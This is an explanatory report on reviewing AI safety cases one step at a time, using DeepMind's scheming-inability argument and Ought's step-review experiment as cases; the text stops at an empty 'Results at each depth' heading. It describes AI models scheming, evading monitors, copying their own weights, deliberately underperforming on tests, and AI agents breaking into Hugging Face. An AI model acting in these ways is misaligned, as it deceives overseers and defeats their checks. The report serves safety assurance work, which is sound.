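# Reviewing an AI safety case one step at a time with separate reviewers

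## What a safety case is and why one would review it in pieces

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's developer writes it, and someone else, such as a regulator, a board or a hired auditor, decides whether to accept it. The practice comes from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, and researchers and companies are now adapting it to advanced AI models. Normally a reviewer reads the whole document. This report examines an alternative in which the argument is split into small steps, each step goes to a reviewer who sees no other part of the case, and the verdicts are combined into a decision.

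Definitions of an AI safety case vary in how much a developer has to show. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, in which the developer must argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Both definitions tie the argument to a setting, so a company that changes how it uses a model may need a new safety case even if the model stays the same.

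### A safety case in three lines

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model for six months but worries that the model might copy its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) to a computer outside the company's control.

- **Top claim:** During the six months, the model will not copy its weights out of the company's servers.
- **Premise 1:** The model cannot do any of the twenty hacking and file-transfer tasks on a list. *Evidence:* test records in which it failed all twenty.
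- **Premise 2:** Every way of copying the weights out requires at least one of those twenty tasks. *Evidence:* a report from a red team, a group hired to attack the system, on the routes its members could find.

Each of these lines contains a claim, a statement that can be true or false. The top claim is the one the whole case is meant to establish. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the common scheme of claims, arguments and evidence. An argument links what we know or assume to the claim in question, and evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. A diagram of the case is a claim tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the tips.

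A step is one conclusion, the premises offered directly for it, and the reasoning that links them. The example has three steps: from the two premises to the top claim, from the test records to premise 1, and from the red team's report to premise 2. A real case has many more, because developers break a vague top claim ("the system won't cause a catastrophe") into specific bad outcomes and argue against each one separately, as Clymer and colleagues recommend.

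### Are the premises true, and does the conclusion follow?

A reviewer of the top step can ask whether its premises are true. The testers may have set up the tasks badly, so that the model could have done some of them, or the red team may have missed a route. The reviewer can also suppose that both premises are true and ask whether they give the top claim enough support.

In the example, the top claim doesn't quite follow from the premises. Premise 1 is about the model on the day of the test, while the top claim covers six months. If the company retrains the model in the third month, or connects it to new software tools, the top claim could be false even though both premises were true when the developer wrote them. Someone who knows nothing about hacking can spot this gap. If instead the red team overlooked a route, premise 2 is false, but the reasoning from the premises to the top claim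 is no worse.

From here on, a valid step is one whose premises, if true, give enough support for its conclusion. Logicians call an argument valid only if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, a standard that would reject nearly every safety case for an AI model. Lee and colleagues explain that classical safety arguments are typically deductive, because engineers build an aircraft control system, for example, to a precise specification and can reason from it. Developers of AI models find out what a model can do after they have trained it, and they often have no agreed right answer to test it against, so they rely more on induction and statistics. For example, if a model fails twenty tests of a capability, it probably lacks that capability, but the failures don't prove it. How much support is enough is therefore a matter of judgement.

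The obvious way to repair an invalid step is to add a premise. The example is a simplified version of what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, and their standard form includes several premises missing from the three lines above. One is that the model will remain incapable of the tasks even as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. Another is that fine-tuning (extra training, here on demonstrations of the task) reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. A third is that the red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI systems themselves. They expect developers to have trouble justifying this third premise, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. Adding these premises makes the step valid, but it also gives the developer more premises to defend.

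A step reviewer, who is shown one step and not the rest of the case, judges only validity and takes the premises as given. Whoever reviews the step beneath assesses premise 1, which is the conclusion of that step and is supported by the test records. At the tips of the tree there are no further steps to review, but someone still has to check that the records are genuine and complete, which reviewing the reasoning can't establish.

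### Reasons for splitting the review

Safety cases in the nuclear industry run to hundreds of pages, and the raw material behind an AI safety case can be far larger. An investigation at OpenAI gives some idea of the scale. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, studied the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. They weren't reviewing a safety case, but someone with a week to review a large one would be in much the same position. If separate reviewers each check one step, they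 can work in parallel, and none of them has to keep the whole argument in mind.

Nobody is expert in every kind of evidence a safety case can use. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, including formal methods, field data, expert judgement and studies of a model's internal mechanisms. A reviewer of the whole case has to take some of this evidence on trust. If the case is split into steps, a security engineer can judge the step about containment and a statistician the step about sample sizes.

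Splitting the review could also help when evidence is confidential. A developer may have good or bad reasons to keep the details of a security weakness or its training methods from most outsiders. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, allow the company to withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Where the concern is genuine, one cleared reviewer could see the sensitive test records and judge whether they support premise 1, while everyone else sees only premise 1. Splitting doesn't help with evidence that the developer shows to nobody.

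Reviewing a safety case in pieces can also reduce bias. People tend to forgive gaps in an argument when they like its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Reviewers of AI safety cases may well like the conclusion, since some work for the company that wants to proceed and others may hope for its next contract. A reviewer who sees only a claim about fine-tuning results and the data offered for it may not know which verdict would help the company. This protection is weakest near the root of the tree, because the reviewer of the top step has to read the top claim.

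Finally, the author of the safety case may be more capable than the reviewer. Clymer and colleagues expect that AI systems may eventually become so complex that people have to rely on AI advisors to justify their safety. The resulting argument could be too complex for any human to understand as a whole, and a reader who doesn't fully understand a long document can finish it without noticing where it went wrong. The hope is that the same reader could still judge one small step, just as someone who could never have found a proof can check a line of algebra in it. This may not hold if the author is trying to mislead the reader, which is a separate and harder problem.

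These reasons support different procedures. Length and limited expertise are reasons to divide up the work, which a company could do while letting every reviewer read the entire document. Confidentiality and bias are reasons to hide the rest of the case from each reviewer. The capability of the author is mainly a reason to make the steps small. Someone persuaded only by length and limited expertise should probably prefer specialists who each review one chapter and can read the rest when they need to.

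### Factored cognition

The method rests on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people who each have little context can together do a complex task. Ought, a research organisation, developed the idea from 2018. It was interested in proposals for training AI systems on human judgement when the full question is too hard for a person to judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to AI assistants, and a new model learns from the combined answer. In debate, two AI systems argue over a question until the dispute narrows to a point small enough for a human to judge. Both proposals work only if good judgements about the parts combine into a good judgement about the whole.

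Ought studied the conditions under which such a division works, using human participants and no machine learning. The closest thing to a trial of step review is one of its experiments, in which each participant saw a single step of an argument.

Not every task can be split among people who each see only one part. A clerk can check one invoice without seeing the company's accounts, but a hundred people who each read one page of a novel could not tell you much about whether it is any good. Safety cases look more promising than most complex tasks because the author has already done much of the splitting by laying out the argument as claims with premises under them. The reviewers also only have to check the argument, which is often easier than producing it.

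It is still unclear whether the context a reviewer needs will fit on the page along with the step. In the example, a step reviewer has to know what counts as "the company's servers", which a definition can supply. But the reviewer might also need to know that the company plans to retrain the model in the third month. If that fact is elsewhere in the case and the author saw no reason to mention it with the step, the step may look better than it is. The hypothesis could hold for some safety cases and fail for others, depending on how much relevant background an author can write down in advance.

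The standard for step reviewers also depends on how they are used. If they are to replace whole-case reviewers, they must do about as well as a competent person who has read everything. If they work alongside whole-case reviewers, they only need to catch some errors that the others miss.

### Who now asks for safety cases and outside review

Demand for both grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. OpenAI said this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear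 power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, whether inside or outside the company.

They also call for several senior managers to review the safety case, each with the power to veto the training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This spreads the decision over several people, but they are all employees reviewing the same case. By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or deployment.

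The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies commit to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company has considerable freedom in deciding what its outside review involves. An Illinois law will require audits from 2028.

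OpenAI has since proposed a broader rule. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December. They left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. To show that its safeguards were adequate, a company would need something very like a safety case, and someone would have to judge it.

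The nearest thing to a review in pieces is the set of assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has linked these to its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Four organisations take part, each with its own subject. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will examine:

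- training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions;
- strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These four claims could easily be premises under one top claim. A single team of six, with access to models, training data and staff, examines whether all four are true. Nobody in the published plan is responsible for checking whether the four together would be enough to support the top claim. Another assessor, Transluce, receives some of OpenAI's safety case documentation as background for assessing the company's alignment tests.

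We found no developer that has had step reviewers review its safety case. This is weak evidence that none has, because few companies publish their safety cases and an internal trial could easily go unreported.

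## Splitting a safety case into steps and preparing each reviewer's sheet

Before reviewers can assess a safety case one step at a time, a coordinator has to draw it as a claim tree, cut the tree into steps, rewrite each step so that a stranger can follow it, and decide who gets which step. The case's author could draw the tree, but it is probably better for someone else to do the rest, because the author has an interest in phrasing the steps generously. Engineers developed most of the technique for ordinary reviews, in which one person reads the whole case.

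### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Google DeepMind has published a safety case short enough to split into steps here. In it, Mary Phuong and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The outline below follows the account in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), an outside team's review of the argument. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the argument when it decided to deploy the model or had meant it as research.

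DeepMind argues that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is top human-level stealth, roughly the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled people can. The other is basic situational awareness, roughly knowing that it is an AI model in a particular setting and being able to use that knowledge. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, so it could not cause such harm. Slightly reworded, the claim tree looks like this:

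- **Top claim:** In this deployment, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
  - To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - It needs top human-level stealth.
      - Ordinary oversight stops human staff from causing severe harm.
      - The company will oversee the model at least as closely as it oversees its staff.
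      - The model is enough like a human employee for the comparison to hold.
    - It needs basic situational awareness.
  - The model lacks at least one of the two.
    - It lacks top human-level stealth.
      - The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires.
      - The model does worse than humans on those tests.
    - It lacks basic situational awareness.
      - A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness.
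      - The model fails those tests.

The three claims about oversight spell out an analogy with human employees that DeepMind makes in a short paragraph. DeepMind offers test results, published papers and what it calls threat modelling as evidence for the lowest claims. If each of the eight lowest claims takes one step to infer from its evidence, the whole case has about fourteen steps.

### Two notations for drawing the tree

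Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw an argument as a diagram. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of engineers maintains, covers claims, evidence, context and the links between them. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", the reasoning that connects goals is a "strategy", and a reference to evidence is a "solution". Adelard, which makes software for these diagrams, explains that GSN also has boxes for context, which defines terms or describes the setting; assumptions, which the author does not support within the argument; and justifications, which give the reason for choosing a strategy. The 2021 version added a way to draw counter-arguments. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes a plain claim tree like the one above as a simplified form of GSN.

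Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name, but it sorts arguments into a few standard types. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author as the DeepMind review, uses three of them. A safety case can break a claim into parts (decomposition), replace it with a similar claim that is easier to assess (substitution), or support it directly with evidence (evidence incorporation). A side-claim then states why the premises are enough. In one of the paper's examples, a developer claims that it needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI offline. Three premises each cover one activity in the response. The seven-day limit follows only if the developer adds a side-claim that staff will carry out the three activities one after another without delay. Once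 the side-claim is written down, a reviewer can ask whether anyone has ever handed work over without delay.

The choice between GSN and CAE matters little for step review. GSN's boxes correspond to the lines of a reviewer's sheet, while CAE's side-claims help expose hidden premises. Whether the author has filled everything in matters more. DeepMind left out many side-claims and often attached evidence to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim, so a coordinator would have to write the missing parts or send the case back for them.

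### Cutting the tree into atomic arguments

*A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021), written at NASA and the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, gives the most detailed published method for assessing an argument piece by piece. It divides the argument into "atomic arguments". Each contains one step, meaning a single conclusion with its immediate reasoning and premises, plus any definitions and defeaters. The primer defines a defeater as a statement that may cause the audience not to believe the conclusion.

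Holloway and Wasson want the reasoning written on a separate line from the premises. In ordinary prose, some readers would accept the claim that Joe is an excellent baseball player because he plays for an excellent team. An author who has to write out the reasoning separately has little to write except the fallacy that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts.

To cut up the DeepMind tree, the coordinator takes each claim that has something beneath it and copies out that claim with the layer directly below. The top step is pure logic. Let *H* stand for the model being able to cause severe harm, *S* for its having top human-level stealth and *A* for its having basic situational awareness. Then:

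1. *H* → (*S* and *A*): the harm requires both abilities.
2. Not *S*, or not *A*: the model lacks at least one.
3. Therefore not *H*.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines and denies the third contradicts themselves, regardless of their expertise in AI. Two more steps are just as mechanical. If the harm requires stealth and requires awareness, it requires both. If the model lacks stealth, it lacks at least one of the two.

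The symbols are reliable only if each letter means the same thing throughout, so someone has to check the wording before relying on the logic. In Barrett and colleagues' wording, one branch of the case is about "basic" situational awareness, while a claim in the other branch is that the model lacks "sufficient" situational awareness. If those are different levels, the two lines no longer combine into a valid argument, and writing *A* for both hides the problem.

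Human reviewers should spend their time on the other eleven or so steps, which need judgement. For example, no rule of inference settles whether a comparison with human employees shows that an AI model needs top human-level stealth, or whether poor scores on a handful of tests show that a model lacks an ability.

### Holloway and Wasson's method for a single assessor

The method has four parts. The assessor isolates one atomic argument, interrogates it, and iterates until none remain. It makes no difference whether they start at the top of the tree, at the bottom or in the middle. Then they integrate the results. To interrogate an atomic argument, they ask four questions:

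1. **Is the syntax proper?** There must be one conclusion that can be true or false, at least one premise, and a statement of the reasoning. Any term without a well-known meaning needs a definition, and references to documents must point to the right version.
2. **Are the premises acceptable?** Each has to be believable and relevant. A premise is relevant if believing it makes the conclusion at least a little more likely to be believed.
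3. **Is the reasoning acceptable?** It has to be relevant and consistent with current knowledge. This can change: after an air accident, investigators may find that something engineers had dismissed as too unlikely does happen, and from then on nobody can accept reasoning that dismisses it.
4. **Is saying "yes" to the conclusion justified?** The assessor has to know how much confidence the decision requires and judge whether the argument gives that much.

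A premise can be believable because everyone accepts it, specialists in the field accept it, accepted documents support it, or everyone involved has agreed to assume it. If the case argues for the premise elsewhere, the assessor takes it as given for the time being, as a step reviewer would. Holloway and Wasson insist that the assessor must not think "I'm unsure of the premise, so I'm unsure of the conclusion".

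They illustrate the fourth question with a man called Jeremiah, who was asked to pick a number from 1 to 20 and did so. If every number is equally likely, the probability that he picked one below 12 is 11 in 20, or 55%. That is high enough where the standard is "more likely than not", as in an American civil trial, but far too low for "beyond a reasonable doubt". An assessor therefore can't answer the fourth question without knowing which standard applies. For harder arguments, they suggest trying to think of plausible defeaters and asking whether any is believable enough to matter.

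Integration consists of checking whether every atomic argument passed and whether every path down the tree ends in premises that the audience believes. If an argument failed and the aim is to repair the case, the assessor finds every other argument that uses its conclusion as a premise, marks that premise as not believable, and assesses those arguments again. The assessor repeats this until no new failures appear.

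Holloway and Wasson say the method is suitable for a trial but do not claim that anyone has used it on a real project, so it is best treated as a careful proposal with good exercises.

### What changes when each step goes to a different person

In the *Primer*, a single assessor, called Ashley, does all of this. Giving each atomic argument to a different person changes several parts of the job.

The coordinator takes over the syntax question and can answer it for every step before any reviewer starts. Holloway and Wasson consider this question mostly objective and expect any two assessors to agree on the answer. The integration question about where the paths end doesn't require someone who understands the argument either, and they think a simple computer script could answer it.

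Definitions take more work when a safety case is split into steps. In Holloway and Wasson's notation, a definition that appears once applies everywhere, which suits Ashley, who has read the definition. Because a step reviewer sees only their own sheet, the coordinator has to keep one list of definitions and copy the relevant ones, word for word, onto each sheet. Otherwise one reviewer may approve a step about "basic" awareness while another approves a step that uses "basic" for a different level.

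Step reviewers can presume the premises are true somewhat more easily because they can't see the argument for them, which leaves less to worry about. But specialists will have their own opinions, such as an AI tester's views on whether stealth tests are any good, so the sheet has to include a request to set those opinions aside.

Reassessing the case after an argument is rejected is the hardest part to divide. If the reviewers reject the argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness, Ashley can check the claim above it and see that the case still holds, because lacking stealth is enough. A step reviewer told to assume both premises has not considered what happens without one of them, so the coordinator would have to send out a new sheet with the premise removed, ideally to a new reviewer.

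The outside review of the DeepMind case divided some of the work in a similar way. To check the logic, two members of the team each took a separate branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. This shows that a small team can divide the checking of a real AI safety case by branch. But all six members had read the whole paper at the start, so we don't know from this review how well people would do if they saw only their own part.

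### A reviewer's sheet for the stealth step

A sheet has to contain everything the reviewer needs, including premises that the case leaves unstated, which are easy to miss. In one of Holloway and Wasson's exercises, an engineer argues that a system is suitable for installation on an aircraft because it has three properties. Ashley is told to accept that it has all three, but still does not accept the conclusion, because nobody has stated that the relevant authority accepts those properties as grounds for approval.

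Below is a possible sheet for the step from "the model failed the stealth tests" to "the model lacks such stealth in deployment." The premises are DeepMind's, reworded. The reasoning is an attempt to fill in what DeepMind left unstated. The rebuttal draws on doubts that Barrett and colleagues list, some of which DeepMind had already raised.

> **Conclusion.** In the deployment described below, Model M does not have top human-level stealth.
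>
> **Premises. Please assume that both are true.**
> 1. Model M does worse than humans on the stealth tests.
> 2. The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires.
>
> **Reasoning.** A model with top human-level stealth would do at least as well as humans on tests that require it.
>
> **Definitions.**
> - *Scheming:* covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend.
> - *Top human-level stealth:* the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans can.
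> - *Stealth tests:* five tests of covert behaviour, such as covering up the traces of a forbidden action or wording banned content so that a monitoring system misses it.
> - *Deployment:* the developer's own staff use the model inside the company. *(The developer must list here the model's tools, memory and permissions, and who monitors it.)*
>
> **Required confidence.** Almost certain, defined here as at least 95%.
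>
> **Rebuttal.** The testers mainly examined the model by itself. In deployment it works with tools, memory and other software, which might let it conceal things it could not conceal alone. Low scores also set only a lower limit on the model's ability, because the testers may have failed to bring out everything it can do, or it may have done badly on purpose.
>
> **Question.** Assuming the premises are true, how likely is the conclusion? ____%
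>
> **If you cannot judge from this sheet,** please leave the question blank and write down what is missing.

The final question follows Ought (2020), which asked its participants how likely a claim was, given the subclaims or quotations beneath it. DeepMind did not say how much confidence the decision required, so the 95% is only an example. The right figure depends on how the coordinator combines the verdicts.

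Asking reviewers for a percentage is contentious. Holloway says in a footnote that nobody has yet found a mathematical theory of confidence, and that when someone does, it won't be probability. He would presumably ask for a yes or no against a standard stated in words. But a percentage lets the coordinator distinguish a reviewer who was almost persuaded from one who wasn't persuaded at all.

A reviewer may also give a high percentage because they already believed the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer thinks it 90% likely that no current model has top human-level stealth, and writes 95% after reading the sheet. The premises raised the estimate by only five points. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe measures of how much the evidence changes a reviewer's estimate. The simplest is the difference P(C|E) − P(C), where P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence and P(C|E) the probability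 after it. Another is the logarithm of their ratio. The difference is 0.05 for the reviewer above and 0.45 for one who goes from 50% to 95%. Both reach the 95% threshold, but the second found the premises much more informative. It seems worth having the coordinator ask for P(C) before showing the premises, which adds one line to the sheet. Otherwise a step could pass because the reviewer is generally optimistic about AI models, even if its premises give very little support for its conclusion.

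The strength of this step depends on what "reflect" means in premise 2. If it means that the tests capture every kind of stealth a scheming model would need, low scores make it unlikely that the model has the ability, and most of the remaining doubt is in the rebuttal. If it means only that the tests draw on some of the same skills, the step is much weaker. The author can make this sheet easy to approve by choosing the stronger reading, but the reviewer of the sheet beneath then has to decide whether five tests capture every kind of stealth needed.

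### Putting each doubt on the right sheet

Barrett, Fox and colleagues sort defeaters into three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater challenges the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference, by showing that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if the evidence itself is sound.

Undermining defeaters don't belong on a sheet like the one above, which asks the reviewer to assume the premises, because they would confuse the reviewer. For example, DeepMind acknowledged that its human results for comparison were few and noisy. This is a doubt about premise 1, so it goes to the reviewer who judges whether the results show that the model did worse than humans.

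The possibility that the model did badly on purpose is harder to assign to a sheet. Barrett and colleagues' list counts it against the claim about the model's scores. But the scores are low whether or not the model was trying, and the possible error is in inferring low ability from them, so the doubt goes on the stealth sheet. A coordinator who filed it one level down could lose it, because the reviewer there might correctly reply that the scores are low.

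### How small to cut

The stealth step could be split in two, because it contains one inference from the model's scores to what it can do by itself and another from there to what it can do with its tools and permissions in deployment. An expert on testing AI models is the natural reviewer for the first and a security engineer for the second. Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence moderately good for the narrow claim that the model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but weak for the broader claim about deployment. This suggests that separating the two claims would be informative.

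Each cut also requires the coordinator to word a new intermediate claim and find another reviewer, and it adds another chance of a wrong verdict. A cut can also hide doubt. Suppose the first reviewer is 90% sure that the model by itself lacks top human-level stealth, and the coordinator counts that as a pass. The next reviewer is then told to assume the claim as plain fact. The method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues use deliberately treats a claim as true once the evidence for it is weighty enough. This keeps the logic simple, but somebody has to record the remaining 10% of doubt.

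A reasonable rule is to ask what would make a step fail. If the answer involves two unrelated things that different experts would know about, the step is probably too big. If a reviewer can't think of anything that would make it fail, it may be pure logic, and the coordinator can merge it with its neighbours or have a computer check it. For such steps, Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend using only two rules of inference. One combines several claims into a single "and" claim, and the other infers B from A and "if A then B". The DeepMind argument uses other rules, but an author could rewrite it to fit by adding side-claims.

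### How much context to show

Hiding the rest of the case from reviewers may reduce belief bias less than one would hope. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) gave people one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence, each a claim followed by a reason. People who believed the claim found the argument sounder, even though there was no larger document to influence them.

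So the coordinator also has to consider what a reviewer can infer from a single sheet. Calling the model "Model M" instead of "Gemini 2.5 Pro" helps if the reviewer has opinions about Google. But anyone who reads the stealth sheet will still guess that the developer wants the answer "lacks stealth".

If a sheet gives too little context, reviewers may assess different deployments. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A reviewer who pictures a few research teams and one who pictures the whole company could give very different answers to the stealth sheet, and both could be right about the deployment they had in mind. The sheet's definition of the deployment therefore has a gap for the developer to fill, and the coordinator should not fill it with a guess.

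Reviewers will find gaps in their sheets that the coordinator missed. They could send questions to the coordinator, who could add each answer to every copy of that sheet, so that everyone reviewing the step judges the same thing. Some answers would reveal other parts of the case. If a step can't be judged without those parts, it may need a reviewer who sees the whole case.

### Whether to include a rebuttal

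The argument for including a rebuttal is that the author chose everything else on the sheet. A reviewer with ten minutes may not notice that testing a model by itself differs from testing it with its tools, but an opponent who has thought about the step for a week can point this out in two sentences. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want people from outside the company to look explicitly for such flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

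*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) found that reading counter-arguments as well as arguments did not make people more accurate when they answered questions about a text they could see only part of. Step reviewers also can't see most of the material, but they judge whether one statement on the page supports another, while the people in the experiment had to work out what a hidden text said. A counter-argument may be more useful when the reader can check it against what is in front of them, but the result is still a reason not to assume that rebuttals help.

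Reviewers will also learn to suspect any sheet with a rebuttal if an opponent writes rebuttals only for the steps that look weak. So either every judgement step should have a rebuttal or none should. A cautious coordinator could ask the reviewer for a percentage before and after they see the rebuttal, to measure how much it changed their mind.

The debate experiment also let people abstain when they weren't sure enough of an answer, and the last line of the sheet gives reviewers the same option. Without it, a reviewer who lacks the necessary information may write 50%, which looks the same as a considered judgement that the conclusion is as likely to be true as false.

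### Keeping one reviewer from seeing two steps

A reviewer who sees two steps of the same case can carry doubts from one to the other, or work out the top claim. The risk is greatest for a step and the one directly above it, because the lower step's conclusion appears as a premise on the upper step's sheet. The stealth and awareness steps of the DeepMind case aren't directly connected, but they are so similar that a reviewer who saw both could guess the rest of the case.

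The simplest rule, one sheet per person per case, requires many reviewers. With eleven judgement steps and three reviewers for each, the DeepMind case would need thirty-three people. Barrett and colleagues had six people, who worked about a day a week for three months and read everything. An organisation that reviewed many cases at once could give each person one sheet from each case. A developer with a single confidential case and only a handful of people cleared to see it would need a looser rule, such as never giving anyone two neighbouring steps and logging who has seen what.

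Even the strict rule fails when the case is public. DeepMind published its argument with a diagram, and the specialists best able to judge the stealth step are also the most likely to have read it. They will recognise the case even if the model's name is changed. Most good reviewers will probably say they recognise it if asked, so the coordinator can ask each one and record the answer with the verdict.

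## The Ought experiment on reviewers who see one step

The best evidence on whether step reviewers can catch a false argument comes from an experiment that William Saunders and four colleagues ran at Ought, which published it in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Each person saw one step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the step was to be valid. With settings that the researchers chose after seeing the results, 10 of 24 arguments for true claims passed, compared with 1 of 25 for false claims. But people disagreed widely about the same steps, and with a different setting 8 of the arguments for false claims passed.

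### An earlier design that grew too large

Ought had spent much of 2019 on a more ambitious design, described in its *What we do and why* (2019). A judge had to pick the correct answer from two answers to a question about a text, such as what a critic thought of a music album, while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole text. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong but plausible answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, a new judge had to choose between the experts' replies in the same way, and this continued until a judge decided without asking anything. Neither expert could lie about the text's contents or where a quotation appeared in it.

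By October 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments, and the questions kept branching for over two months without anyone reaching an answer. Participants invented tactics, but many only suited the rules of the game or the music reviews. They also made avoidable mistakes, such as misreading the question, and one mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought concluded that it should give the same piece of work to several people and let them vote.

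The 2020 experiment is much simpler. It resembles a strategy Saunders had suggested for the earlier game, which was to have the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format before anyone judged it. The argument then has a fixed size, and several people can judge each step. This is also closer to how a safety case is reviewed, since the author finishes the case before the reviewers start. However, a reviewer who notices something missing can't ask about it.

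### Arguments about film reviews

An expert, meaning someone who had read the whole film review, wrote a top claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and Ought treated that opinion as the correct answer. The expert then built a claim tree to support the claim, whether or not it was true. A different expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotations from the review. A rebuttal might show that a supporting quotation means something else in context.

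Each argument came in three versions:

- **Depth 0:** the top claim alone, with no argument.
- **Depth 1:** the top claim, quotations that support it, and rebuttals. This is a single step.
- **Depth 2:** the top claim, several subclaims beneath it, quotations beneath each subclaim, and rebuttals. This gives one step at the top and one for each subclaim, or about four in total.

The reviewers, whom Ought calls judges, answered different questions depending on where their step was. At the bottom of a depth-2 tree, a reviewer read one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and said how likely the subclaim was to be true. At the top, a reviewer assumed that all the subclaims were true and said how likely the top claim was. Everyone gave a credence from 0% to 100% and a written explanation. A depth-1 reviewer saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttals, from a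 film review that could be 5,000 characters long.

The experts wrote arguments about 51 film reviews. For 49 of these, at least four people judged each step, and Ought says it analyzed only those 49. It collected 2,722 judgments in all, including 1,552 about the 207 steps in the depth-2 trees. On average, that is seven or eight judgments per step and about 32 per tree.

### From credences to a verdict

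To turn several reviewers' credences about a step into a yes or no, Ought took a chosen percentile of them and counted the step as valid if the result was above a chosen threshold. An argument passed only if all its steps counted as valid, which is the weakest-link rule.

The median is the 50th percentile, and a lower percentile gives more weight to the sceptics. If *n* people judge a step and their credences are listed from lowest to highest, the *p*th percentile is at position 1 + (*p*/100)(*n* − 1), with linear interpolation when that position falls between two credences. In Ought's example, four reviewers give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile is at position 1.75, three quarters of the way from 10% to 20%, so it is 17.5%.

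The choice of percentile and threshold can reverse a verdict. Here are two invented steps, each with seven reviewers, under three of the settings that Ought reports:

| Credences | 1st percentile, threshold 29% | 25th percentile, threshold 50% | Median, threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step A:** 30, 40, 55, 65, 70, 80, 95 | 30.6%: valid | 47.5%: invalid | 65%: invalid |
| **Step B:** 15, 55, 70, 80, 85, 90, 95 | 17.4%: invalid | 62.5%: valid | 80%: valid |

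Under the 1st percentile setting, the one reviewer who wrote 15% is enough to make step B invalid, because the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest credence. The other six reviewers thought the conclusion was more likely true than not, and most people would probably say that the reviewers of step B were more convinced than those of step A. Under the weakest-link rule, the one low credence also makes the whole argument invalid, and in a tree with 32 judgments there are many chances for this to happen.

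### Results at each depth

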